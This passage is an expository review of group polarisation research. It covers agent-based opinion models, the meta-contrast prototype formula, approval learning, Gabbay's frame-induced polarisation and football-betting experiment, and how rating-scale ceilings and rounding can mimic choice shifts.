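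Brown and colleagues simulated what happens when people can choose their company by placing 10,000 agents on a grid where each observed its eight neighbours. Each agent had a fixed private attitude, and most were moderate, with 63% between 0.4 and 0.6. In each cycle, two agents swapped places if both would be better off. Over 50,000 cycles, agents with similar attitudes clustered, and the attitudes they expressed spread towards both ends of the scale. For example, an agent with a private attitude of 0.2 that had expressed a more moderate one among moderate neighbours could now express 0.2 without standing out.

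The private attitudes were balanced around the centre, so this simulation produced a wider spread of opinion rather than a choice shift. But the same mechanism could produce group polarisation in the laboratory. Suppose four people privately favour 0.7 but usually say 0.6 because their friends are moderate. An experimenter records four answers of 0.6 and then puts the four people in a room together. Each discovers that nobody objects to 0.6 and says something slightly bolder, which makes it easier for the others to do the same. They can all reach 0.7, which is outside the range of their recorded answers, although nobody has changed their mind. They can't go past 0.7, because at that point they are all saying what they privately favour and agreeing with each other.

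This is a precise version of the older idea that being in a group frees people to say what they prefer. It leaves out the competitive form of social comparison, in which people try to outdo each other.

The more the agents disliked standing out, the more their expressed attitudes spread once they had sorted themselves, because they had been holding back more at the start. Brown and colleagues state the opposite at one point in their list of predictions, that people who mind standing out less should polarise more. Tests of the theory should use the version that the simulations support.

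A group can also shift towards a view that hardly anybody holds. In another simulation, Brown and colleagues added a single agent that always said 0.99 to a group in which about 70% of agents privately leaned below 0.5. The agents put nine-tenths of the weight on not standing out, and γ was only 1, so even small departures from the norm were heavily penalised. The new agent's neighbours began to express the minority view, then their neighbours did, until everyone was expressing it and believed it was the majority view. With γ at 20, a lone extremist did not have this effect.

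### A prototype beyond the group's mean

Self-categorisation theory says that people conform to their group's prototype. Salzarulo (2006), in *A Continuous Opinion Dynamics Model Based on the Principle of Meta-Contrast*, gives a formula for finding it. Meta-contrast is the comparison of differences between groups with differences within them. A position x on a scale from 0 to 1 scores highly if it is close to the in-group and far from the out-group:

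score of x = a × D(out) − (1 − a) × D(in)

D(out) is the average squared distance from x to out-group members, and D(in) is the same average for in-group members. The constant a is the aversion to the out-group. The prototype is the position with the highest score.

In a hypothetical case, three people at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 can see an opposing group at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The parameter a is 0.08, the value Salzarulo obtained by fitting the model to a 1995 experiment by Alexander Haslam and John Turner.

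| Position | D(in) | D(out) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, the in-group's mean | 0.0067 | 0.1667 | 0.0072 |
| 0.74 | 0.0083 | 0.2003 | 0.0084 |
| 0.80, the most extreme member | 0.0167 | 0.2567 | 0.0052 |

Moving from 0.70 to 0.74 takes x slightly further from the in-group but much further from the out-group, so the score rises. By 0.80 the loss outweighs the gain. As long as a is below 0.5, the exact prototype is:

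prototype = in-group mean + [a ÷ (1 − 2a)] × (in-group mean − out-group mean)

In this example, the prototype is 0.7 + 0.095 × 0.4, or about 0.738. If all three members conform to it, the group polarises by 0.038. The formula also reproduces the predictions that Hogg, Turner and Davidson tested with choice dilemmas, because it moves the prototype away from any single out-group, and the effects of two equally distant out-groups on opposite sides cancel out.

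In the group-identity explanation, the shift depends on the distance between the groups' means, not on how opinions are distributed within the in-group. Stubborn extremism predicts the opposite, so experimenters could distinguish the two by varying the out-group's position while keeping the in-group's opinions the same.

In this calculation, everyone knows who belongs to which group, but in Salzarulo's main model people infer this from opinions alone. Someone whose opinion is close to x counts mostly as in-group, and someone far away mostly as out-group. A second constant, fitted at 0.36, represents the typical width of a group. Two people at 0.4 and 0.6 see themselves as one group and meet at 0.5, while two people at 0.3 and 0.7 see each other as outsiders and move apart, to about 0.25 and 0.75. Two people who would have split can still unite if someone who differs much more from both of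 them joins.

A moderate member of the group can therefore take the place of an out-group. The earlier group started at 2, 7, 7, 8 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. With the fitted constants, the four high members treat the fifth as an outsider and converge at about 7.9, while the fifth moves from 2 to about 0.4. The mean stays close to 6.4, whereas a majority or median rule would have raised it to 7. The two explanations therefore differ sharply about what happens to the outlier.

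Salzarulo also interprets the confidence of extreme people differently from Deffuant and colleagues, who gave their extremists certainty from the start and let it attract the moderates. In self-categorisation theory, extreme members gain confidence and influence from representing an extreme group well. In a simulation of 100 agents with no special extremists, opinions could end up beyond the most extreme starting position after a single discussion. In a 2018 dissertation, Christopher Weimer rebuilt the model with a smoother measure of influence, aiming to produce stable, varied opinions.

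### Learning from approval

In both of these models, people look at where others stand and adjust. Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, assume something more elementary, that agreement is pleasant and disagreement is not. Each agent can express one of two opinions, for or against, and keeps a running value for each. When it expresses one, a random neighbour agrees (+1) or disagrees (−1), and the agent updates the value of what it said:

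new value = 0.95 × old value + 0.05 × response

The agent usually expresses the opinion with the higher value, but one time in ten it tries the other. Its conviction is the difference between the two values.

Four friends, for example, might all be mildly in favour of something, each starting with a value of 0.2 for saying so. Each time one of them says it, another agrees, and the speaker's value rises to 0.52 after ten such exchanges and 0.94 after fifty. When somebody tries out the opposite opinion, the others disapprove and its value falls towards −1. All four approach maximum conviction without hearing an argument. It makes no difference that the friends who approved were only mildly in favour themselves, because their approval shows which side they are on but not how strongly they feel.

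If one of the four starts on the other side, that person meets only disapproval and eventually switches. Until then, the other three get a mixed response, and their values drift towards one third. Discussion can therefore weaken the majority's conviction before strengthening it. Experimenters could look for this effect by measuring opinions several times during a meeting.

A dissenter with enough allies elsewhere doesn't switch. Banisch and Olbrich show that two opinions can survive side by side if everyone has at least as many contacts who share their opinion as contacts who don't. In their example, someone with two allies and one opponent receives an average response of +1/3 for the allies' opinion. That person keeps the opinion, but with less conviction than someone who meets only allies.

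Since agents express only "for" or "against", a vote before and after the four friends' conversation would show no change. Their conviction shifts, but a researcher would see this only on a questionnaire that asks how strongly people agree. The model's 5% learning rate is also an assumption, so the number of approvals that corresponds to an hour's discussion is unknown.

### Agents that work out who is on their side

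*Co-evolution of groups and opinions in an agent-based model* (Cassells, Vendeville and colleagues, 2025) lets groups form and dissolve as opinions change. At every step, a clustering algorithm finds clusters of similar opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, which the agents treat as groups. An agent is more likely to encounter opinions close to its own. It moves towards an opinion it encounters if the gap is within its tolerance, and away if the gap is larger.

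An agent's tolerance can now differ for insiders and outsiders. Suppose an agent at 0.5 tolerates a gap of 0.3 within its group but only 0.1 outside it, and moves by a quarter of the gap. It would move toward a group member at 0.7, to 0.55, but away from an outsider also at 0.7, to 0.45.

Cassells and colleagues varied tolerance, how far opinions moved and the chance of an encounter, with separate values for insiders and outsiders. Low tolerance of outsiders divided the population most. The other two factors mattered less, and contact within a group could moderate its members or break the group up.

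This is mainly a model of bi-polarisation. If the members of a single like-minded group stay within tolerance of one another, they pull each other equally in both directions and the group's mean has no tendency to move. It shifts only when a second group pushes the first one outwards. Agents also have no lasting loyalty. An agent whose opinion drifts into another cluster belongs to that cluster at the next step, whereas supporters of a political party don't usually change sides so easily.

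The evidence that people move away from distant opinions is weak, but Takács and colleagues, who found no such movement, deliberately avoided mentioning groups. The model shows that their experiments left out a comparison in which the same opinion, at the same distance, is attributed once to an insider and once to an outsider. Mackie and Cooper's recorded discussion came close to this comparison, but it showed only that outsiders have less influence, not that people move away from outsiders' opinions.

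### Telling these models apart from argument exchange

A more extreme mean after discussion doesn't favour any of these models over argument exchange, but they disagree about the conditions under which a shift should occur:

| | Does private opinion change? | Is an out-group necessary? | Can people shift without exchanging arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument exchange | Yes | No | No |
| Social sampling | No | No | Yes |
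| Salzarulo's prototypes | Yes, if people identify with the group | Yes, though a distant member can serve as one | Yes |
| Learning from approval | Yes, it grows stronger | No | Yes |
| Cassells and colleagues' groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most plentiful evidence is on private opinion, and it is awkward for social sampling theory because individuals' own answers also shifted in the experiments by Stoner and Hale. Brown and colleagues can reply that an answer on a confidential questionnaire is still an expressed attitude. In their theory, people have no direct access to their private attitudes, and researchers can only infer them, not measure them, so the theory is hard to refute with any single answer.

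The timing of answers is a better test. If discussion only frees people to say what they already thought, they should become moderate again once they are back among their usual friends. Yet on choice dilemmas the shift lasted for weeks. When Brown and colleagues let private attitudes drift towards expressed ones in their simulation, polarisation fell over time. The theory may describe how people talk in different company better than it describes the lasting effects of discussion.

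Krizan and Baron's experiment, reported in *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas* (2007), directly tested whether groups need an out-group to polarise. Under Salzarulo's formula, a visible out-group on the other side must increase the shift, but Krizan and Baron found no increase. With the fitted constant, however, the increase is less than a tenth of the distance between the groups, which an experiment could easily miss. The stronger evidence against Salzarulo's account is that groups polarised without an out-group in view and their members seldom thought of one. A group with members at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and nobody else in mind has its prototype at 0.7, so on that account it shouldn't shift.

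It is not yet known whether approval alone is enough to produce the shift. Myers's participants shifted after seeing only other people's opinions, but Mäs and Flache's did not. Neither experiment tested the process in the model, in which people state an opinion and then receive approval for it.

In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) analysed 44 groups of three students who discussed political issues for 16 minutes. In half of the groups, they secretly told one member to reuse the others' arguments, with remarks such as "I agree with Andy". In the other half, they told that member to avoid this and not even say "Good point!". Each additional time people stated their view, they became more extreme by 0.44 points on a 29-point scale in the groups where the member reused arguments. In the other groups, the increase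 was 0.14 points and not statistically significant.

The difference between 0.44 and 0.14 was only marginally significant, but it became significant when Brauer and colleagues excluded one group whose members had almost nothing to say about any of the issues. The instructions worked only partly. In a sample of ten groups, members told to avoid each other's arguments still reused six of them on average, compared with eleven in the other groups.

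Brauer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people feel validated when someone takes up their argument, which is close to Banisch and Olbrich's idea. But hearing an argument again from someone else may also make it more memorable, or make the person who first made it feel responsible for it. The experiment changed approval and the repetition of arguments together, so its results cannot show which mattered.

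Separating the effect of approval from that of argument exchange would require a discussion in which members state only which side they favour, without giving reasons. The experimenter could then control how often the others appear to agree. Burnstein and Vinokur would object that people who meet with agreement start thinking of arguments for themselves, so half of the participants should do a distracting task between statements, as in their 1975 experiment. If approval still made the distracted participants more extreme, argument exchange could not explain the shift.

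## Does it matter who talks to whom and how the issue is discussed?

In most of the models so far, people respond to one another on the same scale they use to give their answers. Real groups often decide one thing while arguing about another. For example, military staff choosing how many troops to send may spend the meeting arguing about how hard the enemy will fight. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks*, the final version of their paper on football betting, propose that this difference can make a group polarise. They use "policy" for what the group decides and "rhetorical frame" for what it argues about.

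### Close in argument

In their example, three investors are deciding how much to put into a new company, and argue about whether it will get its product to market:

| | Would invest | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| First investor | $4 million | 60% |
| Second investor | $5 million | 70% |
| Third investor | $6 million | 75% |

The second investor is halfway between the other two in dollars, but in terms of argument is 10 percentage points from the first and only 5 from the third. The second and third therefore find it easier to agree, form a majority at about $5.5 million, and persuade the first to accept it. The group's mean rises from $5 million to $5.5 million. A median rule and Davis's weighting by closeness would both predict no shift, because the investments are evenly spaced.

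To apply the model to three people, first find out which of the other two is closer in argument to the middle member. The final decision is a weighted average of that pair's initial positions:

final decision = a × middle member's position + (1 − a) × the closer member's position

In a fully connected group, where everyone can talk to everyone, *a* is 1/2. In a chain, the moderate and extreme members can talk only to the middle member, who usually sends each message to both of them. The middle member therefore communicates about twice as much as either of the others, and *a* is 2/3. The investors would put in $5.5 million if they were fully connected and (2/3 × 5) + (1/3 × 6), or about $5.33 million, if they were in a chain.

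When positions are evenly spaced and the middle member sides with the extreme one, a fully connected group shifts by half the gap between those two members, and a chain shifts by a third of it. Groups that disagree more should therefore shift further. But if the middle member's arguments are closer to the moderate's, the group becomes less extreme.

Polarisation will be common only if extreme members are usually closer together in argument than moderate ones. Gabbay and colleagues derive this from the ordinary dislike of risk. For an even-money bet that a person has a probability p of winning, a standard approximation gives the best stake as:

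bet = (2p − 1) ÷ [8αp(1 − p)]

Here α is the person's aversion to risk. As people become surer, the average gain per dollar (2p − 1) rises and the uncertainty, which depends on p(1 − p), falls. Each extra point of confidence therefore raises the bet by more than the last. With the value of α that best fitted the later experiment, people bet nothing when they are 50% sure, $1.39 at 55%, $4.53 at 65% and $6.54 at 70%. The rise from 65% to 70% adds $2.01, compared with $1.39 for the rise from 50% to 55%. A one-dollar difference between two high bettors therefore reflects a smaller difference in confidence than the same difference between two low bettors.

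A different frame could have the opposite effect. If the investors argued about first-year sales instead, and expected 10,000, 12,000 and 16,000 units, the first and second would be the closer pair and the group would settle on $4.5 million. Gabbay and colleagues accept that the same issue can make a group more or less extreme depending on what its members argue about.

### An easier question with a different neutral point

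Bookmakers turn an uneven American football game into an even bet by setting a points spread, the margin by which they expect the stronger team to win. If the Seattle Seahawks are favourites by 8 points, a bet on them wins only if they win by more than 8. If they win by less, or lose, a bet on the underdog wins.

Fans can talk at length about which team will win, but few can say much about whether a team will win by more than 8 points. Gabbay and colleagues therefore expect them to argue about the easier question, who will win. The neutral point of that question, a 50% chance of winning the game, differs from the neutral point of the bet.

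The fitted model assumes that winning margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12.8 points. The figures here and below are its results for a 5-point spread. Someone who agrees with the bookmakers bets nothing, yet gives the favourite about a 65% chance of winning the game. Someone who thinks the game is even should bet about $4.60 on the underdog.

| | Bets $0 | Bets $3 | Bets $4 | Bets $7 |
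|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite's chance of winning the game, according to someone who backs the favourite | 65% | 74% | 77% | 83% |
| The same, according to someone who backs the underdog | 65% | 55% | 52% | 44% |

Among people who back the favourite, the chances flatten out as the bets increase. Among people who back the underdog, they fall at an almost steady rate, because these people are on both sides of 50%. The next table applies the formula to fully connected groups:

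| Team and initial bets | Gap in argument, low to middle | Gap in argument, middle to high | Final bet | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite: $0, $3, $7 | 9.2 points | 8.3 points | $5.00 | +$1.67 |
| Favourite: $0, $4, $7 | 11.7 points | 5.8 points | $5.50 | +$1.83 |
| Underdog: $0, $3, $7 | 10.2 points | 11.5 points | $1.50 | -$1.83 |
| Underdog: $0, $4, $7 | 13.4 points | 8.3 points | $5.50 | +$1.83 |

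Both groups of favourite backers polarise. The two underdog groups shift by the same amount in opposite directions, so their average shift is zero. The neutral point of the question can therefore determine which side polarises, even when the bets on the two sides match exactly.

Investors could make a similar substitution. The choice between shares and a bond depends on whether the shares will earn more than the bond's fixed return, but a group may find it easier to discuss whether the shares will go up at all. In that case, the theory predicts that groups favouring the shares will polarise more than groups favouring the bond.

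Gabbay and colleagues expect professional gamblers, who can discuss the spread itself, to polarise equally on both sides. By the same calculation, the gamblers would shift only about half as far as the favourite backers in groups like these. The argument of the person at $3 would fall almost exactly halfway between the arguments of those at $0 and $7, so that person could join either.

### Accept, shift, constrict

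The formula goes straight from the initial bets to the final one. In *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment*, Gabbay also models the conversation itself, with three processes that give the accept-shift-constrict model its name:

1. Accept: a listener is more likely to accept a message from someone who is close in argument. How close the speaker has to be depends on the listener's latitude of acceptance, the range of positions that the listener is prepared to take seriously.
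2. Shift: an accepted message moves the listener's policy towards the speaker's, and moves it further if the gap between their policies is larger.
3. Constrict: agreement narrows the latitude. People who hear from others close to their own position become more certain, and less open to anyone further away.

Gabbay writes these processes as differential equations, which describe continuous change, but a simplified version with separate rounds is enough to show how the mean moves. In this version, the three investors each start with a latitude of 10 percentage points, and the chance of accepting a message falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. After some discussion, the second and third investors find that they broadly agree, and their latitudes narrow to 5 points. For simplicity, all three positions stay where they began.

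| | Chance of acceptance at first | After the second and third narrow |
|---|---|---|
| First investor hears the second | 61% | 61% |
| Second hears the first | 61% | 14% |
| First hears the third | 32% | 32% |
| Third hears the first | 32% | 1% |
| Second and third hear each other | 88% | 61% |

If an accepted message closes a tenth of the gap in policy, then on average the first round moves the first investor up by $126,000, the second up by $28,000, and the third down by $153,000. Apart from rounding, these changes cancel out, as they do in Friedkin's model when everyone is equally open, so the mean stays the same. With the narrower latitudes, the first investor still moves up by $126,000, but the second moves up by $47,000 and the third down by only $63,000, so the mean rises by about $37,000 in one round.

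Influence in this model starts out equal and becomes unequal during the discussion. A researcher who asked the investors afterwards who had influenced whom, as Friedkin does, would correctly find that the first investor had the least influence. This would be because of where that investor stood relative to the others, rather than a lasting trait or lower status.

In this model, people become stubborn because someone agrees with them, not because their views are extreme. The third investor becomes stubborn this way, but if the second had been closer to the first, the two moderates would have become stubborn instead. *Choice Shift in Opinion Network Dynamics* presents this as the model's main departure from earlier ones, which usually produced shifts by placing stubborn agents at the extremes.

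### Groups of three football fans

Researchers rarely test models of opinion change on data they did not use to set them up, and the models can predict such data poorly. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) describes fitting several models to some years of real opinion data and using them to predict later years. All of them failed, and most just repeated the previous year's opinions. Gabbay and colleagues instead put together groups for which their theory predicted different shifts.

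The researchers recruited fans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted those scoring at least 80% on a 19-question test about teams and players. Two or three days before a game, each fan chose a team to beat the spread and bet between $0 and $7 on it, in whole dollars. The result of the bet raised or lowered a bonus that would go to a charity for wounded veterans. Participants received a separate flat fee.

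The researchers then formed groups of three who had all chosen the same team. They varied whether that team was the favourite or the underdog, how far apart the bets were, and who could talk to whom. The lowest and highest bets were $7 apart in high-disagreement groups and $3 to $5 apart in low-disagreement groups. The middle bet was always close to halfway between the other two, so that no two members already formed a majority on the betting scale. In groups that communicated in a chain, the person with the middle bet was always in the centre.

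Each group talked by text for 20 to 30 minutes, and everyone then placed a final bet on the same team. Nobody had to agree, but 159 of the 198 valid groups did. The table shows how much the average bet rose in those 159 groups:

| | Favourite: groups | Favourite: mean shift | Underdog: groups | Underdog: mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 103 | +$1.45 | 56 | +$0.19 |
| High disagreement | 59 | +$1.84 | 22 | +$0.27 |
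| Low disagreement | 44 | +$0.92 | 34 | +$0.14 |
| Fully connected | 37 | +$2.10 | 31 | +$0.14 |
| Chain | 66 | +$1.09 | 25 | +$0.25 |

All three predictions held. Groups that backed the favourite shifted by $1.26 more than groups that backed the underdog. Among the favourite groups, high disagreement added $0.92 to the shift and full connection added $1.01. All three differences were statistically significant, but none of the shifts in the underdog groups was.

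The difference between favourites and underdogs is large in every row of the table, so the mix of groups cannot explain it, although the larger share of high-disagreement groups among the favourites (57% against 39%) could have exaggerated it. The underdog result is less precise. Its standard error is $0.24, so the true average shift could plausibly have been as high as about $0.65.

### Why the underdog groups are a problem for other theories

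The favourite and underdog groups were alike in most of the ways that matter in older theories. Members agreed on a team, presumably for different reasons, and placed similar bets. According to Gabbay and colleagues, persuasive arguments theory therefore predicts a rise in both kinds of group. Social comparison theory does too, because earlier research had found that people tend to admire boldness when the stakes are low.

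The theory that people with extreme positions are more stubborn fails for the same reason. A person who would bet the full $7 is at the end of the scale whichever team they back, so if extremity made people stubborn, groups backing the favourite and groups backing the underdog should both have shifted towards larger bets. The theory might still hold if people who back favourites feel more certain than people who bet as much on underdogs, but a version of this idea that Gabbay and colleagues tested did not fit the data. In that version, each member's bet counted in proportion to how likely they thought the favourite was to win the game.

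The table shows how it compared with the other models. The fit is the probability that a correct model would miss the data by at least as much by chance, so higher is better. The researchers rejected any model with a fit below 0.2.

| Model | Fit |
|---|---|
| Majority that is closest in argument | 0.67 |
| Accept-shift-constrict | 0.33 |
| Average weighted by confidence in the favourite | 0.026 |
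| Majority that is closest in bets | 0.0008 |
| Median bet | 0.0000000002 |

The two passing models both measure how close people are in their arguments. Measuring how close they are in their bets instead, while keeping the idea of a majority, makes the fit far worse. This is the best evidence that the distinction between what people decide and what they argue about matters.

Persuasive arguments theory has a better defence than Gabbay and colleagues allow. An underdog is usually the weaker team, and a knowledgeable fan who bets on it can still list many of the favourite's strengths. If members of underdog groups mentioned those strengths, their unshared arguments would have been more balanced than those of favourite groups, and their bets should have risen less. The researchers kept the transcripts, so someone could test this by counting the new arguments each group heard for each side.

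The success of the simple formula also depends on rounding. Fans could bet only whole dollars, so the simulation rounded every predicted bet up, on the social comparison theory argument that groups value boldness. A predicted $5.50 became $6, and a predicted $4.33 in a chain became $5. These increases are large compared with an average shift of $1.45, but they cannot explain the difference between favourites and underdogs, because the rule was the same for both.

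The researchers otherwise adjusted only one number, the confidence at which a fan would bet the full $7, which came out at 71%. But they compared the model only with 12 averages, each for groups of one type. A model can match such averages and still be wrong about many individual groups.

### What the chain changed

The football result is clearer evidence than Friedkin's inconclusive experiment that who can talk to whom affects the size of a shift. Disagreement does not account for the difference between the two kinds of favourite group, since 59% of the connected groups and 56% of the chains had high disagreement.

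Unequal influence explains part of this well. The person in the centre of a chain has more influence, which keeps the group's mean in place if that person's bet is near it. But unequal influence does not explain why fully connected favourite groups, where everyone's position was equal, shifted the most.

Because the person in the centre always had the middle bet, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a central position from the effect of a central opinion. Putting the highest bettor in the centre would separate the two. For a favourite group with bets of $0, $4 and $7, the model predicts a final bet, before rounding, of $5.50 when everyone is connected and $5 in a chain with the $4 bettor in the centre. With the $7 bettor in the centre, the weights are reversed and the prediction is $6. A chain should therefore reduce or increase the shift depending on who is in the centre.

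Even in a fully connected group, some people usually talk more than others. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024), which compares experiments on numerical estimates, notes that discussion makes some people more central whatever network the experimenter sets up, because they are more talkative or persuasive. Experimenters therefore have to measure who actually speaks to whom, even when they control who can. In the football groups, people sent messages at roughly the rates the model assumed.

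The same comparison found that individuals often became more accurate even when their group's average became less accurate. For example, if the true answer is 5 and two people guess 0 and 10, their average is right although each of them is off by 5. If they then agree on 6, this choice shift moves the average away from the truth but brings each person closer to it.

### One task and one population

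All this evidence comes from bets on six games between December 2014 and February 2015. Most participants were young white men who knew a lot about football. Of the 240 people in the consensus groups, 126 took part more than once, and groups with repeat participants tended to shift less. Gabbay and colleagues found that their three main results held when they allowed for repeat participation. But many groups discussed the same game, so they were not fully independent, and an unusual game could have affected all the groups that discussed it. No replication appears to have been published.

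The final bets appeared in the chat window, so the experiment does not show whether a member was persuaded or only gave in to the other two. The analysis also leaves out the 39 groups that did not agree.

The formula cannot account for some results. Like an averaging model, it cannot move a group outside its initial range, yet about 14% of the low-disagreement groups ended outside theirs. It also makes no prediction for pairs, in which no majority can form. And it consistently predicted too small a shift for fully connected favourite groups, even after rounding up. Gabbay and colleagues speculate that when the highest and lowest bettors argue directly, the winner of the exchange pulls the middle member more than halfway.

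The largest gap is that the theory is about what fans discussed and believed, but the researchers measured neither. They assumed that fans discussed who would win, and calculated each person's view of that from the size of their bet. They propose asking participants for probability estimates as well as bets, and telling some groups which question to discuss. If underdog groups that discussed the spread polarised as much as favourite groups, the displaced neutral point would be a much more convincing cause. If they still didn't polarise, a shortage of new arguments for the weaker team would become the more likely explanation.

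## How much of the shift comes from the measuring scale?

In one experiment, a football fan who wanted to bet $20 could bet only $7. Most other experiments impose a similar limit because their response scales end at "strongly agree". When discussion brings people's views closer together, this limit can make the group look more extreme even if its members have only moved towards the middle of their original views.

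Suppose four people have underlying opinions of 5, 2, 1 and 0, but the questionnaire stops at +3. They give each other equal weight and settle on their average.

| | First member | Second member | Third member | Fourth member | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying opinion before | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Reported opinion before | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Underlying opinion after | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
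| Reported opinion after | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The reported mean has risen by half a point, which an experimenter would call group polarisation, but the underlying mean has not moved. This happens because the questionnaire records all of the moderates' movement but only one of the three points by which the most enthusiastic member's view fell.

Counting how many people moved in each direction, instead of averaging their answers, doesn't solve the problem. Two members of this group moved up and only one moved down. More of Stoner's participants moved towards risk than towards caution, but that alone doesn't prove that their underlying mean changed.

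### Rounding to seven answers

Turner and Smaldino found a related problem while testing their model of stubborn extremists. They rescaled the agents' continuous opinions to run from -3.5 to +3.5 and rounded each to the nearest whole number, as if the agents were filling in a seven-point questionnaire. They write in their abstract that this inflated the shift, but in their discussion that the reported shift could be larger or smaller than the underlying one, and that in extreme cases it went in the opposite direction.

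No agent could hold an opinion beyond the end of the scale, so rounding caused the distortion. The table applies their stubbornness rule to two almost identical groups of three, using the earlier result that such groups settle at the geometric mean of their distances from the extreme:

| Underlying opinions before | All settle at | Underlying shift | Reported answers | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
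| 2.60, 0.70, 0.60 | 1.56 | +0.26 | 3, 1, 1, then all 2 | +0.33 |
| 2.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 1.48 | +0.26 | 3, 1, 1, then all 1 | -0.67 |

In a real experiment with many varied groups, some will round up and others down, so these errors should partly cancel. They probably cancelled less in the simulation, because groups of 25 agents with the same planned mean would have settled at nearly the same point. A ceiling is a more serious problem, because it hides opinions on only one side of the group.

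### Can agreement explain the published results?

Turner took the argument further in a chapter of the 2021 dissertation called "Most group polarization results may be simple conformity". All the rating-scale studies Turner reviewed used a t-test, which checks whether two means differ by more than chance would explain. The test treats answers as metric, meaning that the steps between them are equal. But rating-scale answers are only ordinal. "Strongly agree" is above "agree", but nobody knows by how much, or how far a person's opinion might lie above the answer they chose.

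In Turner's model, underlying opinions follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each person ticks the nearest available answer. On a scale from -3 to +3, everyone above 2.5 ticks +3. The chance of any particular answer is:

chance = Φ((upper limit − μ) ÷ σ) − Φ((lower limit − μ) ÷ σ)

The limits are the lowest and highest opinions that lead to that answer, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Turner assumed that people converge during discussion, which reduces σ but leaves μ unchanged. For each published result, a computer searched for values that would reproduce the mean answers before and after discussion. If it found reasonable values, Turner classified the result as "plausibly false".

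In one of Moscovici and Zavalloni's results on de Gaulle, the mean answer rose from 0.9 to 1.2. Turner reproduced this with an underlying mean of 1.2 throughout and a standard deviation that fell from 2.50 to 1.09. The same means could also come from a real shift, in which μ rises from about 0.9 to 1.2 and σ stays at 1.09. The table uses the formula to work out how many people would give each answer:

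| | -3 | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, if only the spread changed | 7% | 7% | 11% | 14% | 16% | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Before, if the underlying mean shifted | 0% | 1% | 8% | 26% | 35% | 22% | 7% | 0.9 |
| After, in either case | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 28% | 12% | 1.2 |

The published means fit both explanations equally well, but the students' original answers would fit one better than the other. If agreement alone produced the shift, 30% of the students must have started at +3 and a quarter must have started below neutral.

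Agreement can also reproduce the best-known patterns in the literature, making groups appear to shift in the direction they already lean, and further if they lean more strongly. With the same fall in spread, an underlying mean of 0 produces no apparent shift, a mean of 1.2 produces a shift of about 0.28, and a mean of 2 produces one of about 0.45. Finding these patterns therefore doesn't rule out Turner's explanation.

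Turner applied the search to ten influential studies published between 1969 and 2010. Most have come up already, including the Colorado experiment, which David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported in 2010. The main one not yet mentioned is a 1990 study of group identity by Abrams and colleagues.

| Study | Results tested | Results that agreement alone could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, 1969 | 4 | 4 |
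| Myers and Bishop, 1970 | 3 | 2 |
| Burnstein and Vinokur, 1973 | 5 | 5 |
| Burnstein and Vinokur, 1975 | 1 | 1 |
| Myers and Lamm, 1975 | 8 | 4 |
| Abrams and colleagues, 1990 | 10 | 10 |
| Hogg, Turner and Davidson, 1990 | 9 | 8 |
| Friedkin, 1999 | 8 | 8 |
| Krizan and Baron, 2007 | 10 | 10 |
| Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010 | 6 | 5 |

The dissertation gives a total of 55 out of 60 (92%), but the rows add up to 57 out of 64 (89%). Turner calls these percentages worst-case false discovery rates, meaning the share of reported findings that would be wrong if agreement were the true explanation of every result it could explain.

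### A possible error is not a proven one

Turner accepts that nobody can tell without the original data which of these results are false. But the chapter describes the absence of a shift as "equally plausible" and concludes that the model "invalidated" the results of several studies. Neither claim follows from the search, which shows that an explanation without a shift exists but not how likely it is.

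The search was likely to succeed because it could adjust three numbers (μ and two values of σ) to match two published means. If the underlying spread is very large, about half the people tick each end of the scale and the average answer is close to the midpoint. If the mean is high and the spread is small, nearly everyone ticks the top answer. Between these limits, some combination can reproduce any shift that starts on one side of the midpoint and moves further in that direction. A published result could therefore pass the test only if the spread needed to explain it away was unreasonably large, which was a matter of judgement. The search also tolerated errors of up to about 0.1 in each mean, which is a lot when the whole shift is 0.3.

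For some results, the required spread is hard to believe. By the same formula, agreement could explain the French students' shift from 0.88 to 1.69 on American aid only if the initial standard deviation was at least 3.5. About 13% of the answers would then have been at -3 and 39% at +3, which looks more like two opposed camps than a shared leaning. Such a spread is still possible because, according to Turner, the published means pool answers to about a dozen statements on each topic, and people may react very differently to different statements. If the original answers had survived, this would be easy to check.

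Friedkin's eight results make the total harder to interpret. Turner notes that several of their confidence intervals, the ranges of shifts consistent with the data, include zero. Those results were never clear evidence of polarisation, so they should not count as possible false detections of it.

Turner's list of publications described the chapter as a paper in preparation. No journal version or published reply appears to exist.

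### Evidence that is harder to explain away

Dollar awards have no upper limit, so a jury's most severe member can always name the figure they have in mind. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) found that deliberation raised awards, and suggested that arguments for higher awards are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. When people instead rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. The choice of scale therefore affected even the direction of some shifts. Turner points out that the research was funded by the oil company Exxon, which had an interest in the size of such awards.

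Dollar awards have no ceiling, but agreement may still explain some of the increase. If jurors start at $100,000, $200,000 and $3 million and settle on their average of $1.1 million, the award will be far above their initial median even though the mean has not changed. Awards that equalled or exceeded the highest initial figure are much stronger evidence, because a compromise would not normally go that high.

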